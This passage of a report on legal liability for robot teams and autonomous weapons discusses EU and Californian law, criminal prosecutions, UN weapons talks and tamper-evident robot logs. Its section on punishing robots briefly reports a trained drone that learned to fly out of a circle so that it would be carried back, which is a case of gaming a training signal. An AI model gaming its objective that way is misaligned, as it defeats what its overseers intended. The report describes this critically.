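Each country must also write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken earlier steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The German parliament had scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. It passed the law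 that month, and the new rules take effect on 9 December, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Sweden looks set to miss the deadline by a few weeks, since its proposed starting date is 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). With Germany, at least four countries have now passed their laws, and there may be more, because Reed Smith expected Slovakia and the Netherlands to do so in the autumn.

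### The AI liability law that Europe dropped

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a victim proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to what the AI did.

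In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. It formally withdrew it later that year. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the proposal would not have produced uniform rules because each country would have implemented it differently. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, blamed lobbying by the technology industry and predicted legal uncertainty. Both may have been right, since the 27 member states would have implemented the proposal differently, but their unrelated national laws differ even more.

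The withdrawal matters particularly for robot teams. The product rules cover manufacturers, but the operator or integrator may have made the mistake that turned sound robots into a dangerous team. The abandoned law would have made it easier to get evidence from them too, at least if the robots counted as high-risk. Victims now have to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

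California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a robot swarm blocked an exit, for example, its operator could not argue in its defence that the swarm had acted autonomously.

The law does not make anyone pay who would have won on other grounds. Defendants may still present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. Two robot makers and an integrator can therefore blame one another, but not the robots. The parties may also dispute what counts as AI, which the law defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A robot with a learned model clearly fits, but one that follows a fixed rule at a doorway fits less clearly. A judge would probably give little weight to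 a defence that blames the robot in either case, so the law's main effect may be to save victims the cost of arguing about it.

### How China divides the bill

China's Civil Code has rules for several situations that American judges settled case by case. If several people endanger someone and nobody can tell which one did the harm, all are jointly and severally liable, much as in *Summers*. They are also jointly and severally liable if they commit separate wrongs that were each enough to cause all the damage, as with the two fires. If the wrongs caused the damage only in combination, each party pays its own share, or an equal share if the court cannot work out the proportions.

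These rules presuppose that someone has done wrong, but in practice companies may pay without settling whether anyone did. Legal Daily's *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026) describes a show by four humanoid robots in a shopping centre in Linyi, in eastern China, in March 2026. A boy climbed over the safety line, and a robot performing a martial arts routine could not stop in time and hit him with its leg. The rental company paid all his medical costs. In a second case in Hangzhou, a robot tipped over on a red carpet and broke a drinks machine. The rental company said it had told the client to provide a flat floor, while the client blamed the company's handling of the robot. Their contract did not cover the situation, so they settled privately and each bore part of the loss.

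Zhang Li, a law professor quoted in the article, thinks that a rental company that sends its own staff provides a service as well as a machine, so it must answer for its staff's mistakes. An organiser who fails to fence off the audience would be liable for that failure, and a maker would be liable for a faulty design. The robots' interaction did not cause the harm in either accident, but the accidents show that a company may find it cheaper to pay for a small injury than to argue about who should.

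### The warehouse case in court

Suppose the same accident happens in 2027 in California and in an EU country that has adopted the new rules, and that both robots are new enough for those rules to apply.

The makers of A and B are the obvious defendants in a product claim. In Europe, the worker would argue that a robot sold for shared aisles should be able to avoid another robot without pushing over a rack. If both robots were defective, each maker would be liable for the full amount, and neither could reduce its liability under the directive by blaming the operator's map. In California, the worker would claim a design defect. Once the worker has shown that the design was a cause of the injury, California courts can require the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Neither maker could escape liability on the ground that the other robot's push would have been enough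 to topple the rack.

A software supplier would be in a similar position in Europe if its program sent robots into an aisle without checking how old the map was. US courts have not settled whether software alone is a product, so in California the worker might have to prove that the supplier was careless.

The integrator is harder to hold liable than it should be. In Europe it counts as a manufacturer if it wrote the software that links the robots, sells the installation as its own product, or substantially modified the robots. If it only connected them, it provided a service, and the directive does not cover services as such. The worker would then have to prove, in either jurisdiction, that the integrator was careless not to test A and B together. That claim is strong if the contract assigned the test to the integrator and doubtful otherwise.

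The operator is the easiest party to prove careless because it neglected the map. But the worker may not be able to sue it, because in most US states, and in some other countries including Germany, employees generally cannot sue their own employer for an accidental injury and receive workers' compensation instead. A visitor injured in the aisle could sue the operator and would probably win.

The supervisor would be personally liable only if they could have stopped the robots and carelessly failed to. Even then, the operator would normally have to pay a visitor's claim, and the rules that protect an employer from an employee's claim often protect fellow employees too. The site owner had a duty to keep the building reasonably safe. A rack that falls over after one push from a robot may not have been properly anchored. If it wasn't, and anchoring it was the owner's job, the worker would have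 a simple claim against the owner that doesn't depend on the robots' autonomy.

Employers' immunity also affects what everyone else pays. If the operator in the $1 million example is the worker's employer, and so is immune despite being 50 per cent at fault, the integrator and the makers in California would together owe all of the $600,000 for financial losses, but only their half of the $400,000 for pain and suffering. The worker would get $800,000, before any adjustment for workers' compensation, and would lose the other $200,000 because the party most at fault was an immune employer.

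If the map had been correct and no alarm had sounded, most of the negligence claims would disappear. The product claim would survive because it does not depend on anyone having been careless. A European court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect two robots to pass each other in an aisle without bringing down a rack on someone. The makers would probably find it hard to persuade the court that the public is not entitled to expect this.

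## Can anyone be punished, in civilian life or in war?

Under the European product rules, a robot maker may have to compensate the warehouse worker even if nobody at the company was careless. A criminal court, by contrast, usually has to find that the accused had a guilty state of mind before it can punish them. For most serious crimes, the prosecutor must prove that the accused intended the harm, knew it would happen, or was reckless, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. For some crimes, such as negligent homicide, gross carelessness is enough. An operator that forgot to update its map one afternoon was careless, but a prosecutor might call it grossly careless if it left the map uncorrected for a month after two workers had reported robots in the closed aisle.

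The prosecutor must also meet a higher standard of proof. In Britain and the United States, a civil claimant must show that something is more likely than not, while a prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that the integrator skipped the test of robots A and B together, the worker can win on that point in a civil claim, but the evidence is too weak for a conviction. Criminal courts also have no equivalent of the rule that made both quail hunters in California liable, so if only one robot pushed the rack and nobody knows which, a court cannot convict both makers of causing the injury.

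A prosecutor can avoid some of these problems by charging someone with creating a danger instead of causing an injury. In Britain, an employer commits a crime if it exposes workers to a risk it could reasonably have avoided, even if nobody gets hurt. The employer has to prove it could not reasonably have done more. The operator in the warehouse case would probably face this charge in Britain. The court would not need to know which robot pushed the rack, because letting both into a closed aisle was dangerous in itself.

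Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, warn against expecting too much from criminal law. They ask whether a company is criminally negligent merely because it puts a somewhat unpredictable robot among people. They think that rule might be reasonable while such robots are new, but in the long run they would prefer strict licensing and compensation without proof of fault. They also question how much anyone can expect of a supervisor who cannot follow a robot's decisions. But an alarm can make a supervisor easier to convict, because someone who reads a warning and ignores it has knowingly taken a risk.

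### Two prosecutions

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The board also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one and did too little to keep the remaining person alert.

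In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, an endangerment conviction requires proof that the defendant recklessly put another person in danger, but not that they caused a death. The plea therefore avoided a trial over how to divide the blame between Vasquez and Uber.

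The only person punished was the one nearest to the machine, which is what critics mean by a moral crumple zone. Still, Vasquez had only one car to watch, could brake it herself, and was employed to watch the road. A supervisor who looked at a phone while a fleet was working could face a similar charge. It would be harder to convict a supervisor who was dealing with one robot when another hit someone, since a person in charge of 60 machines can't watch them all at once. One prosecutor decided not to charge Uber, but no court ruled on the question, so the case does not establish that companies are safe from prosecution.

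In the second case, prosecutors charged the company. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, which might be sensible after a minor collision, but she was trapped underneath and the taxi dragged her about six metres. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety agency left out the dragging.

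Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence an investigation. In November 2024 the company admitted this and agreed to pay a fine of $500,000. In return, the prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise kept to the deal for three years. The charge named no individual employee, and it concerned what Cruise had reported, not the woman's injuries.

A false report is much easier to prove than gross carelessness in software, because a prosecutor can compare the report with the video. The same charge would work against the operator of a robot team, and may matter more there because outsiders depend heavily on the operator's records. But Cruise knew what its report had left out. An operator that honestly doesn't understand why its robots collided commits no crime by reporting that the cause is unknown. The prosecution also didn't settle whether a company can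 be guilty of an injury that several robots caused together.

### Punishing the robot or its company

The German criminal lawyer Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, thinks the problem of many hands and the unpredictability of robots that learn will often stop prosecutors from tracing harm to one guilty person. In one example he cites, engineers trained a drone to stay inside a circle. Each time it flew out, someone carried it back, so it learned to leave the circle whenever it came near the edge.

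Some lawyers would punish robots. Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder argue that guilt does not depend on free will. They say society attributes freedom to people and punishes them when they fail to meet its expectations, and it might one day treat robots the same way. Other lawyers point out that the law already punishes companies, which have no bodies or feelings either.

Weigend replies that a company can decide freely through its managers, who can respond to a fine by compensating victims and changing how the company works. Engineers can improve a robot by reprogramming it, but that is a repair. Today's robots cannot connect a penalty with something they did wrong, though he accepts that future robots might. He also mentions research in which a fairly large share of the public supported punishing robots, although many of these supporters knew that it would not achieve the usual aims of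 punishment. That may show how much people want somebody held responsible, but punishing a robot could let its owner off lightly.

Weigend would rather extend the criminal responsibility of companies. The US Supreme Court accepted in 1909 that a company can be guilty of crimes its employees commit. European countries have been more hesitant, and in Germany a draft law failed in 2021. There are two main ways to justify such guilt. One is to transfer a guilty employee's crime to the company, which does not work for robots because a robot makes no blameworthy decision to transfer. The other is to blame the company for organising itself badly. Weigend thinks this works for robots, because a company can fail to test them, supervise them or limit what they learn.

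He compares the company to a dog owner, who cannot predict everything the dog will do but can train it and keep it on a lead. Without such a rule, he adds, businesses might replace employees with robots partly to escape prosecution. He would punish a company for harm done by its robot only if the company had control over the robot and benefited from its work, and its people were at least negligent in designing, programming, testing or supervising it.

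Critics object that a company has no conscience and so cannot be morally blamed, and that a fine falls on shareholders, creditors and employees who did nothing wrong. Weigend largely concedes the theoretical point. He thinks corporate guilt is based more on its usefulness in preventing crime than on consistent legal theory, so each country has to decide whether it wants it. Others fear that the threat of prosecution would discourage useful robots, and would prefer to accept some risk and compensate victims through insurance. Requiring negligence for a conviction partly addresses this worry, since a company that took proper care would not be guilty.

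Weigend wants special rules for accidents with several causes at once, but he leaves legislatures to decide which company should then be guilty, and robot teams make that difficult. In the warehouse case, each maker could change its own robot's software, the operator could switch both robots off, and all of them benefited from the robots' work or sale. But perhaps only the integrator had any control over how the two robots behaved together. If a prosecutor charged the makers, each would reply that it had tested its own robot thoroughly. A workable law would probably have to assign one company responsibility for the robots' combined behaviour before any accident happened.

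### When a drone swarm kills civilians

Armies have begun to use swarms, but there is little public evidence about how independently the drones act. Al-Monitor (2026) reports growing concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, a much wider category than swarms. New Scientist reported in 2021 that Israel had used a drone swarm in Gaza that May to find and attack militants. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal described Ukrainian units that chose a target and then sent drones, usually three at a time, which coordinated the timing of their strikes with one another. Neither article describes an investigation into civilian deaths, so the following case is invented.

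Suppose an army sends a swarm of drones to find and destroy rocket launchers in a farming district. The drones share what they detect and attack only if they calculate at least a 95 per cent chance that a target is a launcher. Four of them fly over a row of irrigation trucks, and each puts the chance that these are launchers at 70 per cent (odds of 7 to 3), which is too low for any of them to attack on its own estimate. The swarm then combines the four estimates as if they were independent. Multiplying the four odds together gives about 30 to 1, or 97 per cent, so the swarm attacks and kills 12 farm workers. The estimates were not independent, because the same long shape misled all four drones, so the four sightings were little better evidence than one.

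A state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do in a war, so the army's government could not avoid responsibility by saying the drones had chosen the target. But killing civilians does not always break the law of war. Armies must not aim at civilians, must take feasible precautions to spare them, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If the army never checked whether its drones counted one mistake four times, it probably failed to take a feasible precaution.

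The state would then owe compensation, but nobody can be imprisoned under the law of state responsibility. Compensation can also take decades to obtain. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay $325 million for its conduct in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in a case that began in 1999. The court hears only disputes between states that have accepted its authority, and victims usually cannot sue a foreign state in their own courts over an attack abroad.

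An individual commits a war crime by intentionally directing an attack at civilians. Anyone who deliberately set the swarm to attack farm workers would be guilty, just as if they had fired a gun at them. An officer who reasonably believed the swarm could recognise launchers would not be guilty. The hard case is an officer who had seen the swarm make this mistake in exercises and launched it anyway. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether it would cover such an officer.

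Under command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes their forces commit if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule would apply to a colonel who knew that a drone unit's crew was deliberately attacking a village but did nothing. It fits the case of the irrigation trucks badly, because a drone cannot commit a crime and its crew did not intend one, so there is no crime for the commander to answer for. The commander could also hardly punish a drone, although grounding the swarm after the first mistake would be a reasonable way to prevent another.

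### Does accountability fail?

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, argues that in most cases nobody would be legally responsible for the unlawful harm they caused. Human Rights Watch (2016) accepts that a person who uses such a weapon to commit a war crime could be convicted, but thinks the more likely danger is a robot that unexpectedly does something unlawful. Like Sparrow, the group concludes that neither the robot nor the people who built and used it would then answer for the harm, and it adds that command responsibility would be difficult to impose. According to the group's *Mind the Gap* (2015), even a successful case might not deter future harm or give victims a sense of justice.

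PACE, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, holds that a person who commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon is using it as a tool and remains the criminal. This is true, but Human Rights Watch already accepts it. Lieutenant Colonel Alan Brown of Britain's defence ministry went further at a UN meeting covered in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*. He argued that people already answer for misusing equipment or making bad choices, and that only a change in the law could create an accountability gap.

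Brown is right that someone chose to send the swarm to that district, but governments have tended to avoid the question of whether a court could convict that person. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) points out that everyone agrees humans must keep responsibility for autonomous weapons, but that policy debates have included little discussion of how to hold people responsible in practice.

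Ordinary weapons already leave much the same gap in accountability. In October 2015, an American aircraft with a human crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Swarms could widen this gap because they make it easier for everyone involved to make an honest mistake. If armies used them often, far more deaths might be treated as accidents.

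One proposed remedy is a new offence of negligent deployment. A commander or official would be guilty if they sent out an autonomous weapon without taking reasonable care to find out how it would behave, and it then killed civilians. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone wanted to harm civilians or that a subordinate had committed a crime. In the case of the trucks, the trial would be about whether the commander had asked for test results from farmland during the weeks before the attack. The idea has some precedent in US military law, which already punishes negligent dereliction of duty, though not as a war crime.

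It would still be hard to decide whom to charge, and how far up the chain of command and back in time criminal responsibility should fairly reach. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, points out that several officers may have a say in whether, when, where and how to deploy such a weapon, in addition to the people who designed it. A junior officer who relied on a certificate from the army's testing centre would have a good defence, so the offence would work best if it also covered whoever signed the certificate. Otherwise armies could protect senior officials by leaving the final order to a lieutenant.

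### The UN talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed a list of elements that a future agreement might contain. A conference of all the parties then had to decide in November what to do with the list.

The group's definition of an autonomous weapon suits swarms fairly well. It covers weapons and technical components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", and in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the new wording is looser. In a network, one machine may spot a target, a second confirm it and a third attack,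 and these roles can change from minute to minute, so nobody can be sure in advance which combination counts as the weapon. This uncertainty is awkward for the lawyers who must review new weapons, but the definition at least directs their attention to the machines as a group, which is necessary because a reviewer who examined one drone at a time would never find the error that killed the farm workers.

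The definition seems to leave out some swarms. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's closing discussions, its chair distinguished between a category of targets and a specific group of targets that the attack's planners have chosen. The definition covers a swarm that searches for any rocket launcher, but apparently not one sent against a convoy that officers have already identified, even if the drones decide among themselves which vehicle each will hit.

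The public can read a working draft with detailed clauses on accountability, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), named after the expert group's initials. It dates from nine months before the final session, and the experts later changed parts of it. Its main points on accountability are these:

- States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.
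- States must ensure that individuals are accountable, and must operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command.
- States should give personnel controls they can understand, clear instructions, and training in what the weapons can and cannot do.
- States must have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law of war, and for acting on the findings.

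These clauses would help most with the evidence. An army that properly investigated the attack on the trucks might discover how the drones had combined their estimates. But the draft creates no new crime, so it does not settle what a careless commander is guilty of. The investigations would also be internal, with no duty to publish the results, so the victims' families might never learn what the army had found.

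The experts weakened some of the text in their last week. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, the chair says he cut one paragraph to its essence to avoid "interfering in internal matters". This was probably the clause on investigations, judging by its position near the end. He also removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered weapons manufacture, among other matters. Turkey agreed to the report only on the understanding that clauses with the word "must" reflect duties states already have.

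The July 2026 draft also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which bears on whether investigators could reconstruct an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls this requirement essential in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked governments to keep it. Some delegations objected that the terms had no agreed legal meaning, so the chair added explanations. The ICRC mainly objected that the draft did not prohibit weapons that target people. It also wanted to limit attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon. Such a limit would still have let the swarm hunt rocket launchers and would not have made the trucks any safer.

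In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the report adopted at the talks a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not reflect all the progress made. Governments were divided on whether to negotiate one. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and Austria warned that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would solve nothing.

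The November conference did not commit anyone to a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reports that the parties will keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. According to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

The parties have therefore not decided whether any rules from the talks will be legally binding. If the rules are not binding, a state that ignored the clause on investigations would break no new legal duty, although its existing duties under the law of war would remain. Even a binding text might leave it to national courts to punish individuals, since the 2025 draft names no international court and no penalties. Because the parties decide by consensus, a single government could block the result again in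 2028.

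## What must be recorded, and how can the record be trusted?

An army investigating the hypothetical attack on the irrigation trucks would need each drone's own estimate, the messages the drones used to share those estimates, and the formula that combined them. Someone investigating a warehouse accident needs the same kind of evidence, and often has to get it from a company that may be liable.

### What an investigator needs

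Most robots already keep logs, but engineers usually design the logs for finding bugs. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) gives an example of why such logs may not be enough. A cleaning robot works alone in a room with a vase, and an hour later its owner finds the vase in pieces. The log lists every bumper press, most of them caused by walls. The robot hits walls about 5 seconds apart when it is turning and 30 seconds apart when it crosses the room, so a hit after 15 seconds was probably something else. It could have been the vase, or a frightened cat that then jumped into the vase. If the robot had also recorded its position every five seconds, the owner might know what it hit.

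Kacianka and colleagues want records to be sound (everything in them really happened), complete (nothing that belongs there is missing) and tamper-proof (nobody can change them afterwards). Completeness is the hardest to achieve, because a log captures only the kinds of event that its designers expected. Kacianka and colleagues therefore recommend that makers be able to add new kinds of entry once the machine is in use.

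For a robot team such as the one in the warehouse case, an investigator would want at least the following:

- Sensor data would show whether robots A and B detected the worker, the rack and each other.
- Internal decisions, with reasons if possible, would show whether A turned to avoid B or was simply following its route.
- Messages should be in the logs of both sender and receiver, because one robot may send a message that the other never gets.
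- Software and map versions would reveal that both robots were using an outdated map.
- Human commands need a time, a sender, and a note of whether the robot obeyed.
- Stops that nobody ordered are easy to overlook, because a supervisor who does nothing leaves no command to log. The supervisor's console therefore needs a log of its own.

Nobody can keep all the raw data for long. *Boxi* (2025) describes a research unit with cameras and laser scanners that fits on a robot and records about 25 gigabytes in 10 minutes. Sixty robots with the same equipment would record about 9 terabytes an hour. Warehouse robots usually have simpler sensors, but someone still has to decide in advance what to save.

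### The ethical black box

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it an ethical black box, because they thought it would be irresponsible to put robots among people without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of a standard for it, covering social robots, which deal directly with people.

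The box receives data from the robot but sends nothing back, so it cannot affect what the robot does. One record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person, another lists what the box contains, and the rest describe the robot's operation. They can include sensor readings, camera images, commands from people, and a code and a reason for each decision. The box can store both the position the software commanded for a motor and the position the motor reached, which helps an investigator tell a bad decision from a stuck wheel. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

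Winfield and colleagues suggest saving motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and pictures every ten. A robot moving at 2 metres a second covers 4 metres between sensor readings, so robot A could push a rack and back away with no reading of the push. Most of the fields are also optional, so a robot could comply by recording little more than the time, whereas a modern flight recorder tracks more than 1,000 quantities.

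*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse accident that volunteers acted out in Bristol in February 2024 so that investigators could try out a black box. In the scene, a worker called Paul wears a powered exoskeleton to help him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on working without a supervisor, the exoskeleton loses power, and a box drops on his face. Two investigators who had not seen any of this interviewed the people involved and examined the black box's log, which held 12 readings per second.

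The investigators were confident about the second accident, because every reading had dropped to zero when Paul fell. They could not establish whether he had pushed his colleague. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, but the investigators did not want to rely on it because an unplanned fault had stopped the box from recording the muscle sensors.

In principle, a broken recorder could also have produced the zeros. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. A heartbeat from the supervisor's console would be equally useful in the warehouse case, because it would help an investigator tell whether the supervisor did not press the button or the console had crashed.

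The investigators found the log hard to read without an expert on exoskeletons, and wanted software that could play it back. They thought they should have studied it before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened. The trial involved a single machine. Investigators of a robot team would have the same difficulties with each log, and would then have to fit the logs together.

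### Why separate logs do not make a team log

In their governance scheme for swarms, Winfield and colleagues treat the ability to analyse a failure as a matter for the whole swarm. The draft standard, however, describes a box for one robot. It has a field for Wi-Fi signal strength but none for messages from other robots, although makers may add their own fields. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) anticipates separate standards for driverless cars, healthcare robots and toys. Robot teams would need their own standard too, because the most important evidence may be in how their logs relate to one another.

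Hunt and Hauert suggest that either each robot in a warehouse swarm keep its own log or a supervisory system record the whole floor. A ceiling camera would record A, B and the rack together, using a single clock. It would not show what either robot had detected or decided, so it is better to have both kinds of record.

#### Clocks that disagree

Suppose A's log records its push at 7.20 seconds past the minute and B's log records its own at 7.24. If each clock may be wrong by 50 milliseconds, B could have pushed first. The same error makes it uncertain where each robot was at a given moment. A robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 10 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, which may be the difference between touching a rack and missing it.

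The draft standard has a separate field for the robot's own time in case it differs from the box's. But even time stamps from a single clock can be confusing. In the draft's worked example, record 13, a command to resume work, is stamped almost 11 seconds earlier than record 12. This is presumably a copying mistake, but an investigator who found the same thing in a real log would have to decide whether to trust the order of the records or their time stamps.

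The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed in 1978 how to order many events without relying on clocks. Each machine keeps a counter and adds 1 for every event. When it sends a message, it attaches the counter's current value. The receiver sets its own counter to the larger of the two numbers, plus 1. Later researchers replaced the single number with a list of counters, one for each machine.

In a variation on the warehouse case, the supervisor does order a stop, but only for robot A. There are three messages: A notifies B that it is entering the aisle, B sends an alarm to the supervisor's console, and the console sends A the stop order.

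| Event | Single counter | List (A, B, console) |
|---|---|---|
| A sends its message to B | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B receives it | 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| B sends the alarm | 3 | 1, 2, 0 |
| The console receives the alarm | 4 | 1, 2, 1 |
| The console sends the stop order | 5 | 1, 2, 2 |
| A pushes the rack | 2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| A receives the stop order | 6 | 3, 2, 2 |

An event always has a lower number than any later event it could have influenced through messages, but a lower number does not necessarily mean that an event happened first. For example, A's push has number 2 and B's alarm has number 3, yet B may have sent the alarm before the push. With the lists, one event definitely came before another if no number in its list is higher than the matching number in the other list and at least one is lower.

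By that test, A pushed the rack before it received the stop order, even if its clock was wrong. The lists do not show whether the supervisor had already pressed the button when A pushed the rack, because A's number is higher in one list and the console's number is higher in the other. The investigator still needs accurate clocks to determine that.

Counters also miss any influence between robots that doesn't involve a message. If B swerves because its sensors detect A coming towards it, A has influenced B without sending it a number. This is a serious limitation for swarms, since their robots often react to one another's movements.

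#### Where a command came from

A provenance graph records that B actually used A's message in raising its alarm, whereas the counters show only that the message could have influenced it. Engineers draw each message, decision or file as a point, with arrows back to whatever it came from. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published a standard vocabulary for such graphs that distinguishes things, activities, and the people or organisations responsible for them.

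In the example, arrows run from the stop order back to the alarm and from the alarm back to A's message. A's decision to enter the aisle leads back to a version of the map, and the map leads back to the technician who last edited it. An investigator could follow these arrows from the accident to the operator's mistake without reading a day's logs.

The software has to record these links when the events happen. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) has each message cite the earlier ones its sender acted on. But a link is only an unverified record made by the sender's software. If B's program automatically cites A's message whenever it raises an alarm, the link does not prove that A's message made any difference.

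#### Lost messages and lost robots

If robot A's log contains a message that robot B's log does not, the message may have been lost, B may have failed to record it, or somebody may have tampered with a log. Numbering the messages makes gaps easier to spot, because if B received messages 17 and 19 from A, it should also have received 18.

In ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, the standard recording tool saves messages by subscribing to them, as any other program would. A message can therefore reach the recorder but not the robot that needed it. *ros2probe* (2026) describes a tool that observes whether messages arrive, get lost or are resent. In the warehouse case, this could show whether a warning from A reached B.

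When a robot is destroyed or goes missing, its log may be lost too, as happened with five drones at Lake Eola. Robots can reduce this risk by sending copies of important records to neighbouring robots or to a server. Records from the last second before a crash are the hardest to save because the robot may not have time to send them.

### When the record keeper may be liable

A complete log is of little use if its owner cannot or will not produce it. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The Tesla's driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

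Within minutes of the crash, the car uploaded its crash data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that an expert for the victims then recovered traces of the upload from the car's computer, and that Tesla found the file on its servers. Tesla's lawyers said the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything on purpose. In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company one-third at fault and held it liable for about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

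An outsider can hardly tell whether a company has lost a file or is hiding it. Here, the traces in the car proved that the file had existed and showed where it had gone. Robots could leave such traces deliberately, by sending a receipt for every upload to someone outside the company. Cryptography can make the receipt small and keep the data private.

#### Digital signatures

A robot that signs its messages has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. It combines the message with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has been changed.

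A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed that exact message. The message may still be false or give the wrong time, and the robot may have sent others. If someone else has the robot's key, the signature is also weak evidence that the message came from the robot. An operator that holds the keys of all its robots, for example, could write new messages after an accident and sign them. Makers can lock each key inside a chip that will not release it, but then the customer has to trust the maker, which may also be liable.

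The draft standard for the ethical black box uses a weaker protection, a checksum that does not rely on cryptography. The checksum reveals accidental damage to a record, but a person who edits the record on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match.

#### Hash chains

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. It is easy to calculate, but nobody has a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint under a good modern method. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it:

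hash of entry 5 = H(entry 5, hash of entry 4)

where H is the method of calculation. If someone deletes or changes entry 3, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of entries 4, 5 and everything after them.

An operator with the whole log can still change entry 3 and recalculate the rest, or cut off the end of the chain, so someone else needs a copy of the latest hash. Suppose the operator sends that hash to its insurer every minute. If it later rewrites anything from before the last copy was sent, the log will no longer match that copy. The insurer learns nothing about the warehouse, because nobody can work back from a hash to a long log. A match proves that the entries existed when the operator sent the hash and have not changed since, but not that they were true.

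#### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a hash chain can mean going through a large part of the log. In 1979 the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described a structure that avoids this. With four entries, a computer first hashes each one. It then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results to get a single number, the root.

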